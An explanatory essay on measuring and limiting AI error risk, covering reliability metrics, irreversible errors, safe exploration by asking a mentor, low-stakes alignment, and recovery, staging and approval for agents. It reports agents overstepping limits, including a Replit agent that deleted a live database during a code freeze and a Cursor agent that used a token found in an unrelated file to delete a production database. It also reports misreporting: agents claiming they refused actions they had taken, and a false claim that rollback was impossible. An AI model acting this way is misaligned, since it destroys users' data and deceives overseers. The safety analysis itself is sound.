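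The forecast is sensitive to the slope of that line. If the chance rises only fivefold at each further step, the most dangerous of 100 million questions has a 1 in 1,600 chance, one-sixteenth of the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest checking how well each extreme-value curve fits and adding estimates of uncertainty. They also assume that past questions resemble future ones, and hope that this is true for many kinds of risk. They are more confident about extrapolating further, writing that a forecast for billions of questions needs only slightly more extrapolation. That seems too confident, because small errors in the slope multiply at every step, and a new kind of question might not lie on the line. Their suggestion to update forecasts after release is more convincing, since developers can then compare them with what real users ask.

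Developers can also search for questions that lead a model to give harmful answers. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would trigger it.

### How often and how badly

Tests of AI agents have usually reported the share of tasks completed correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 80%, but one always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task. The paper's consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated attempts. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. A firm could let the first agent work alone on the tasks it always completes, but the second agent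 could fail any task.

The safety measures separate frequency from severity. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules, such as a ban on destructive actions. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks with a violation, where low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.9 for compliance and 0.75 for harm. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 for compliance and 0 for harm, so compliance alone would favour it.

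This is a clear improvement on a single accuracy figure, but its range of weights is too narrow for the most costly errors. A severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, but one of system B's errors costs 10,000 times as much as one of system A's. Averaging also hides rare disasters. If an agent commits 99 minor violations and one severe one, its harm score is 0.7425, barely below the 0.75 it would get if all 100 were minor.

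*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as commonly *heavy-tailed* in severity, which means that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. The average cost of such failures is very hard to measure. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of tasks, and 999 failures in 1,000 cost $10 while the other costs $1 million. The average failure costs about $1,010. A test of 10,000 tasks will produce about 100 failures, with a 90% chance that none is a $1 million failure. In that case, the testers will measure the failure rate accurately but underestimate the average cost per failure by a factor of about 100. By the rule of three, 100 cheap failures show only that no more than about 3% of failures are expensive.

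The same paper recommends judging everything an agent does during a task, because an agent can take a dangerous step and still give the right final answer. This would also reveal more near misses. The paper also warns that comparisons between agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge, so even a large test may not give a stable ranking.

### When the safety argument is wrong

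Each of these methods produces a number by way of an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

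Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. That accounts for almost all of the total risk, which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure.

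It is not pessimistic to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model of the particular situation or its calculations. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. These figures are a rough guide to the error rate in careful risk assessments, but that rate would have to be vastly lower before we could safely take an estimate like one in a billion literally.

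Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument behind that figure had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the quoted figure.

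A flaw in an ordinary risk estimate could mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is almost zero, the true risk can hardly be any lower. A more serious objection to the formula is that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is usually a guess. If the readers in the first example had chosen one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been only about two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that the report's figure is too precise to rely on, but it can't provide a reliable replacement.

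A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If each argument independently has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. If the second argument is flawed in 10% of the cases where the first is, perhaps because both use the same data, the total risk is about one in 10 million.

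The same reasoning shows that a firm can gain only a limited amount from more testing. Suppose it has tested a model on 3 million cases without an error, and treats the error rate as one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the test was faulty, perhaps because the answer key came from a similar model, and that the error rate in that case is one in a thousand. The overall rate is then about 11 in a million. Testing ten times as many cases with the same answer key would lower it only to about 10 in a million, so the firm would do better to have someone check the answer key.

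## What changes when an error cannot be undone?

A firm that runs system A loses $100 about once in every hundred decisions, and it can make up each loss from later gains. An *irrecoverable error* is one whose harm nobody can undo or make up for later. If such an error also ends the decision-making, as when an aircraft crashes or a firm goes bankrupt, adding up losses no longer describes the risk, and we have to multiply the chances of surviving each decision instead.

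Suppose each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance of surviving n decisions is 0.9999^n, which is about 90% for 1,000 decisions, 37% for 10,000 and 1 in 22,000 for 100,000. More decisions only raise the chance of catastrophe here, whereas they make system A's average loss more predictable.

The risk also limits what the firm can expect to earn. If each decision it survives brings in $1, the expected total from an unlimited number of decisions is 0.9999 + 0.9999² + 0.9999³ + …, or $9,999. Planning for a million decisions instead of 100,000 adds about 45 cents to the expected total. Halving the risk would roughly double the total.

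With any constant risk, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. To have a chance of lasting indefinitely, the firm needs risks that fall quickly enough. If S is the sum of the risks of all its decisions, then

1 − S ≤ chance of survival ≤ e^(−S)

Catastrophe is eventually certain unless the probabilities of a fatal error at each decision add up to a finite sum and no single decision is certain to be fatal.

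A firm that makes 100 of these decisions a year has an annual risk of about 1%. If the risk stays at that level, the firm has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If it halves the risk every year, the annual risks add up to 2%, so it has at least a 98% chance of never failing. If the risk falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually. But the firm would have a 93% chance of lasting 1,000 years, so that certainty may matter little in practice.

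Over a limited period, the firm needs to keep the sum of the risks small. For a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions, the average risk per decision has to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 3 million error-free decisions to demonstrate that, and would have to make them where a failure does no permanent harm.

These calculations treat the risk as known. Suppose instead that engineers see a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that causes a fatal error once in 1,000 decisions, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. The risk on the first decision is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance of surviving 10,000 decisions is about 90% rather than 37%, because only a flawed system can fail, and it will almost certainly do so within that many decisions. Errors with a shared cause can therefore improve the odds for a firm that can't survive even one, although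 they are bad for a firm that could have absorbed them separately.

It isn't obvious which errors are irreversible. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, instead consider whether anyone can repair the consequences. A manufacturer who makes too much of a product can make less next time but can't recover the money spent on too large a factory, a loss that rarely matters to the economy as a whole. Using Yellowstone's geysers to generate power would eventually destroy them for everybody, whereas a legislature could reverse a decision to protect them.

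### Regret and its hidden assumption

In *online learning*, a well-studied area of machine learning theory, an agent (the system that makes the decisions) faces one case after another and has to perform well while it learns. Its *regret* is the total reward of a reference policy, such as the best fixed rule, minus the agent's own total. The usual guarantee is that average regret per decision approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

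Total regret can keep growing while the average per decision approaches zero. If total regret is √T dollars after T decisions, it grows from $10 after 100 decisions to $1,000 after a million, while the average falls from 10 cents to a tenth of a cent. That is a very good result for a firm that can afford to lose $1,000.

The same pattern is disastrous if the agent's mistakes are fatal. In the table below, the risk of catastrophe is 1% on the first decision and then falls with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is 0.1% on the hundredth and 0.01% on the ten-thousandth.

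| Decisions | Average risk per decision | Sum of the risks | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 0.19 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 1.99 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 19.99 | 2 in a billion |

Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that researchers who adopt the usual goal implicitly assume that catastrophe is impossible. Most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. In the standard theory this is safe because an action has no lasting effect on later cases. In reinforcement learning, where actions affect what happens next, theorists typically assume that the agent can recover from any situation or that somebody resets it after each attempt.

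Without such assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trying an untried action risks permanently low rewards, but the agent may miss the high rewards if it ignores that action.

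### Agents that must try everything

Some theorists ask only for *asymptotic optimality*, which means that an agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a bad state it can't escape meets this standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

Even this lenient standard is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their proof covers agents that meet the standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. If such an agent permanently stopped trying some course of action, its observations would still be consistent with an environment where one more try brings the highest possible reward forever. In that environment, it would never meet the standard. The agent can therefore never permanently stop trying any course of action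 it keeps getting the chance to try. If each try of one such course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without that ability incapacitated, because almost any advanced agent that can act in the real world can also get itself destroyed. Their theorem assumes that the agent cannot get near-perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

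One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. Most people accept the risk of missing out, and an agent can too if its designers give up the guarantee. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another may start to give 1 forever at some unknown time. At first the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action already gives 1, and trying it once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 gives no reward, the chance that the action will ever give one falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops. It may miss a better reward by stopping, but in a dangerous environment it would also avoid further risk.

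Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing the decision to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over a decision.

They considered letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead, and think this would be better if the mentor could always recognise them. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger when an agent proposes it. Human reviewers may likewise approve a dangerous plan that they would never have come up with. Mentee's main drawback is that its full form has to weigh every computable model of the world, which no real machine could do.

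### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues wanted an agent that could avoid catastrophe without such calculations. In each round of their model, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs:

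chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of surviving and the agent has a 97% chance, regret is 0.02. As runs get longer, Plaut and colleagues require both total regret, not just the average per round, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

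To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to other cases. The model therefore assumes *local generalisation*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe as doing what she would do in this one:

extra risk from copying ≤ L × distance between the two cases

If L is 0.1 and the cases are 0.001 apart, copying adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000.

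These assumptions alone aren't enough. Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with no pattern from one section to the next. If L is 1, the dangerous action's risk can reach 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and average 1 in 40,000.

An agent that handles a million cases and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them learns the safe action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries very little risk, but the risks add up to 11.25. The agent's chance of survival is therefore about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

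In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of cases, there is always some environment of this kind in which the agent's regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. In such an environment, the number of sections has to be well above the number of questions but well below the number of cases. With a million sections in the example, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would have an 88% chance of surviving.

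The positive result also assumes that the mentor's rule comes from a known family of rules simple enough to learn in the standard theory. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the family's *Littlestone dimension* or *VC dimension*, which describe how many different patterns of decisions its rules can produce. At least one of the two must be finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the cases must also not be too concentrated in a small part of the range. A mentor who intervenes whenever a reading is above some threshold would qualify if the readings are spread fairly evenly. The mentor in the impossibility result doesn't qualify, because her rule can have any number of unrelated sections.

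Under these assumptions, both regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks the mentor approach zero. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule. It occasionally asks the mentor about a randomly chosen case and reduces the weights of the rules that got it wrong. For each new case, it picks a rule according to the weights and works out which action follows from that rule. It then looks for a similar past case in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

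The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similar cases limits the harm from each. A thousand mistakes that each add a risk of at most one in a million reduce the chance of survival by at most 0.1 percentage points. The mentor in effect returns the agent to a setting where each error does little harm, because the agent acts alone only when a mistake would be minor.

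The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in settings where actions can permanently change what is possible later. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but makes her own choices. If the agent gets permanently stuck in a bad situation that the mentor avoids, its regret includes everything it misses afterwards. Asymptotic optimality does not count that loss. They prove that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also has average regret that approaches zero in this one, because the situations it encounters stay close to those the mentor would have reached. They believe this is the first such guarantee for settings with infinitely many possible situations and no resets.

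### How realistic are the mentor and the similarity measure?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error in each round, an agent with the same risk has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid such applications without one.

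The mentor also answers at once, however many questions arrive. A real team of reviewers can fall days behind when conditions change, which is when an agent would find many cases unfamiliar. Such a delay is a much smaller problem for an agent that can safely wait for an answer than for a driverless car in traffic.

It may also need to ask very often. In the 2025 paper, the guaranteed limit on the share of cases in which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to

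T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions, or separate measurements, that describe a case. The table uses this rate alone and ignores constant factors, so it shows the trend and doesn't predict how often a real agent would ask.

| Dimensions | Share of questions after a million cases | After a billion cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² cases for the share to fall to 10%. The number is so large because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole range of possible cases, which grows enormously with each added dimension. Plaut and colleagues expect that collecting examples in advance would considerably reduce the number of questions.

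The similarity measure is probably the harder problem. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would treat two very different cases as similar. Likewise, an invoice from a thief may differ from a genuine one only in a few digits of the bank account number.

The agent needs exact distances, though it doesn't need to know L or how the best measure works. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built. They also show that without local generalisation the agent can't avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's rules have a finite VC dimension. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation. For now, it is useful for showing what a safety case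 would have to establish about the mentor, the range of cases and the agent's ability to recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), set catastrophes aside to work on a simpler problem. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. If conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

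His formal definition uses two quantities. The largest difference that one decision can make to the total outcome, assuming that every later decision is a good one, is ρ. The delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, is k. The goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to be at most about

ρ × k × √T

The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining. The definition is useful only if this loss bound is small compared with everything at stake, which is the small-cost regime applied to machine learning.

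Suppose one decision can lose at most $100 and the system learns from each decision only after making another 1,000. Taking the unstated constant as 1, the limit for a million decisions is $100 million, or $100 per decision. No decision could lose more than that anyway, so the limit guarantees nothing. If the delay is only ten decisions, the limit falls to $1 per decision. A firm can therefore get a stronger guarantee by detecting and correcting errors sooner, even if the errors don't become cheaper or rarer.

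Because ρ includes all later consequences, a decision that costs $5 today but permanently closes off a $10 million opportunity has a ρ of about $10 million. For the same reason, a system that can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people isn't in a low-stakes setting, even if each of its actions looks trivial.

The √T limit has been proved only for a class of simple learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano argues that a similar limit should hold for neural networks, and says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

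He also warns that low stakes don't make a system safe if people can't understand what it is doing. A situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody recognises as harmful. Retraining corrects only the errors that somebody can detect, so small, unnoticed losses can accumulate without limit.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. They concluded that if development is permanent and better information is on the way, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

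Suppose a government can dam a valley now or wait until next period to decide. The dam is worth $10 million in each period. The untouched valley is worth $8 million this period. Next period, it will be worth $16 million if researchers find a medically useful plant there and $2 million if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Nobody can restore the valley once the dam has flooded it.

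| Policy | This period | Next period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Never build | $8 million | $9 million | $17 million |
| Decide next period without the research | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million |
| Decide next period after the research | $8 million | $13 million | $21 million |

Building the dam now is worth $3 million more on average than never building it. But if the government waits for the research, it can keep the valley should it prove to be worth $16 million and build otherwise, for an average of $13 million in the next period. Waiting is therefore the best policy. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the table compares only averages.

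The difference between the last two rows, $3 million, is the *quasi-option value*, or what the information is worth to a government that waits. The government's net gain from waiting instead of building now is only $1 million, because waiting gives up $2 million in this period. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how to use the quasi-option value correctly. The government should build now only if the advantage over never building exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to build later without new information. Here the advantage is $3 million and the two values add up to $4 million, so the government should wait.

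Irreversibility doesn't always make waiting the best choice. If the valley were worth only $6 million in this period, waiting would bring $19 million and the government should build now. OECD's *Quasi-option value* also stresses that waiting gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. In the example, waiting without the research would cost the government $2 million.

Asking an expert can be better than waiting. If a botanist could settle the question today, the government would build immediately if the valley was worth little and preserve it otherwise. Its average total would be $22 million, so it should be willing to pay her up to $1 million instead of waiting for the research. An agent makes a similar trade when it asks its mentor before taking an irreversible action.

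Fisher and Krutilla assume that developing the valley doesn't affect what people learn about it, which they consider plausible for research on wild species. They note that if only development could provide the information, some development might be best even though it could be a permanent mistake. Firms are often in this position with a new model, since they can't learn everything about its errors until they use it. Such a firm should start with decisions whose worst errors it could live with permanently.

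The argument also holds only if waiting keeps both choices open. If a hospital delays a risky operation until a test result arrives, the patient may die in the meantime, so delay can also be an error that cannot be undone.

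## How can costly errors be made recoverable?

Whether an error is permanent often depends on what somebody did before it happened. If a program deletes a firm's customer records, the firm can restore them if it made a copy the night before. Without a copy, it may have lost them for good. The copy greatly reduces the cost per error without changing the program's error rate.

Suppose an automated system makes a serious error in 1% of tasks. The error costs $100,000 if it is permanent and $500 if the firm manages to restore everything. Let p be the error rate, r the chance that restoration works, C the cost of a permanent error and c the cost of a restored one. Then

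expected loss per task = p × [r·c + (1 − r)·C]

| Chance that restoration works | Expected loss per task | Share from permanent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | 100% |
| 50% | $502.50 | 99.5% |
| 99% | $14.95 | 67% |
| 99.9% | $6.00 | 17% |

Restoration that works 99% of the time reduces the expected loss from $1,000 to about $15. Two thirds of the remaining loss comes from the 1% of restoration attempts that fail. With restoration, the system would have to make errors in 67% of tasks before the expected loss returned to $1,000. It can also be better to improve the restoration before the system. Raising the restoration's success rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the expected loss to $6, while halving the system's error rate cuts it only to about $7.50.

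The 50% row shows what happens if the error that destroys the data also tends to destroy the backup. A firm's monthly restore drills show how often restoration works on an ordinary day, but the formula uses the chance that it works after this particular error. If the error has even a 1% chance of also destroying the backup, the expected loss rises from about $15 to $25.

A firm can test restoration as often as it likes by deliberately deleting a copy of its data. After 300 restorations without a failure, the rule of three would let the firm be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% fail. This holds only if the drills reproduce the real error, including any access the system has to the backups.

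Restoration makes permanent losses rarer but no smaller, so a firm with only $50,000 still can't rely on the $15 average.

### Undo, staging, delay and approval

Restoring a backup returns a system to an earlier state, so it also erases any changes made since. If an agent deletes a shop's orders at noon and the last backup is from midnight, the shop loses twelve hours of orders even if the restoration works.

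An undo is more precise because it reverses a single change. *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, calls an action reversible if a second action returns the outside world exactly to its previous state. Renaming a file qualifies. Many business actions can only be *compensated*, meaning a later action offsets the harm without erasing it. A refund returns the money from a mistaken charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

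In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the *saga*, a way to organise compensation for long database jobs. Each step has a compensating step, and if a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order. A travel program that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply similar ideas to language-model agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating steps in advance, while STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of actions and uses a separate agent to undo them. *POLAR* objects that people can audit the rollback in such systems only after the agent has acted.

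In *staging*, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the live system only after they pass a test or a person's review. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tax agent that reconciles a company's accounts, applies the tax rules and files the return. A firm could let it repeat the first two steps on a copy until the figures were right. Filing has legal consequences, so the firm could hold the finished return until an accountant approved it.

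Delaying execution gives people time to notice a mistake. A *soft delete*, for example, hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Whether a 48-hour wait is long enough depends on how soon somebody misses the data. Customers will report the loss of a booking system within minutes, but an archive opened once a month has only about a 1 in 15 chance of being opened during the wait.

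Having people approve every action beforehand is the most expensive of these methods, and reviewers make mistakes too. Prior approval makes most sense for steps the firm can't reverse or delay.

The approval step has to be outside the model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, found cases of what it calls post-hoc abstention, in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then reports that it refused. A firm that relied on the agent's report would wrongly believe that the action had not been taken.

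### How many agent actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents that use the company's Claude models take irreversible actions. The researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, which are requests by a model to use a program or service, from other companies' software that uses Claude. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

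These figures are a model's estimates, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could, and found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none. They also had to judge each call in isolation. A series of harmless-looking calls can do permanent damage, and a single call doesn't show whether the customer has a backup or whether the action was real or part of a test. The sample covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where long jobs with many repeated edits count more heavily than short ones.

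Only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, but the share of tasks that include one could be much higher. If an agent makes 100 calls per task and irreversible calls occur at random, 55% of tasks will include at least one. The true share is probably lower because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

A small share of actions can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose 0.8% of actions are irreversible, every action has the same error rate, and an error costs $100,000 if the action is irreversible and $500 otherwise. The irreversible actions would then account for 62% of the expected loss. A firm that required approval only for those actions would have to review 8 in every 1,000, provided it could identify them.

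People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That conclusion is reasonable for actions people can undo, but interrupting an agent can't help once it has completed an irreversible action.

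### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

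The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin had a way to recover, but the agent's answers nearly dissuaded him from using it, so a firm should get its information about recovery from a source other than the agent that made the mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

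A second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, a start-up that makes car rental software. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent ran into a credential that didn't match, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database in nine seconds.

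Crane said the deletion also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports. He began reconstructing what he could from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. But Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, then recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware.

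Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. After the deletion, the backups looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the command directly, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands and also delayed the deletion of backups. The token also gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required.

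So the same deletion was reversible by one route but, as far as the customer could tell, permanent by another. A firm that classifies actions only by name would miss this difference.

The outage also shows that a restored error can be expensive. If each restored error in the opening example cost $20,000 instead of $500, the expected loss with 99% restoration would be $208 per task, and 95% of it would come from restored errors. The firm would then gain more from making restoration faster than from making it more reliable.

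Both companies got their data back, but two publicised cases can't show how often recovery succeeds.

### Which actions can an agent undo?

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility and apply them to 536 tools that agents can use. Their rules use the details of a request as well as the tool's name, default to the worst case when information is missing, and specify what the system must save beforehand to make restoration possible.

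Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118, or about a quarter, had a draft label that disagreed with the one implied by the tool's own description. An AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched the draft labels. A firm that uses such labels to decide which actions need approval could fail to flag a dangerous one.

They also ran controlled recovery experiments with files, a small database, web browsers and Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Recovery depended on what the system had saved, what had changed since, and which recovery method they used. They say their evidence doesn't show that the classes reduce harm in real use.

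Another benchmark, *UndoBench* (2026), tests whether agents can recover from faults that the researchers introduce. Its main test focuses on cases where a tool makes a change but the agent never receives the confirmation. An agent that simply tries again might pay the same bill twice.

*UndoBench* measures recovery only on tasks that the agent can complete when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent normally completes 60 of 100 tasks. After a fault, it completes 45 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Its overall success rate after a fault is 45%, but its recovery rate is 75%. The overall rate would understate how well the agent recovers, because it includes the 40 tasks that the agent fails even without a fault.

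*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint. It also keeps a record of the failed attempt, because without one the agent would probably repeat the mistake.

### Environments that can go back

Ang and colleagues want the systems where agents work to make changes reversible. They argue that people judge automation by its worst outcomes, so a higher average success rate won't persuade them while a disaster remains plausible. Their main proposal is *branching*, in which the agent gets an isolated copy of the current state, tries its changes there, and keeps or discards the result.

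The branch has to include everything the work depends on, such as the database, files, running programs and open connections. If the system copies and rolls back only the database, a program may keep using the structure from before the rollback and write data in the wrong places. If the system copies only the program, the program's trial changes will reach the real database.

*BranchBench* (Ang et al., 2026) tests databases by repeatedly creating a branch, changing it and evaluating the result. None of the five systems tested completed the benchmark. As the number of branches and simultaneous users grew, systems designed for branching took 5 to 4,000 times as long to read data. Systems designed for fast queries were 25 to 1,500 times slower at creating branches. In one 1,000-step search, Neon completed 3% of the steps and DoltgreSQL 17% before the two-hour limit.

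The test was demanding because an agent exploring many solutions may need thousands of short-lived branches. A firm that only wants a checkpoint before each risky change needs far fewer, so the results don't show that ordinary rollback is impractical.

In early trials, their own checkpoint system saved a gigabyte of files and memory in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds, however many there were. At that speed, an agent could save its files before almost every action. But these trials measured speed, and nobody has yet shown how much such an environment reduces losses when agents do real work.

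### Setting autonomy by consequence and reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes setting how much freedom AI should have in software security by five properties of an action: how much harm it would cause if wrong, how quickly someone could undo it, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

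Under his rules, software may sort security alerts by itself. It may also block a suspicious address without asking, provided the block stays within limits a person has set and expires automatically. It needs a person's approval to disconnect a live machine unless someone has tested a way to restore the machine automatically. If an action falls outside the agreed limits and there is no time for approval, the software shouldn't be able to take it.

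Ghanem calls this article conceptual and reports no experiment, but he says how others could test his claims. One claim is that when there are many actions, people who check a sample of reversible ones afterwards will catch more errors than people who have to approve every action.

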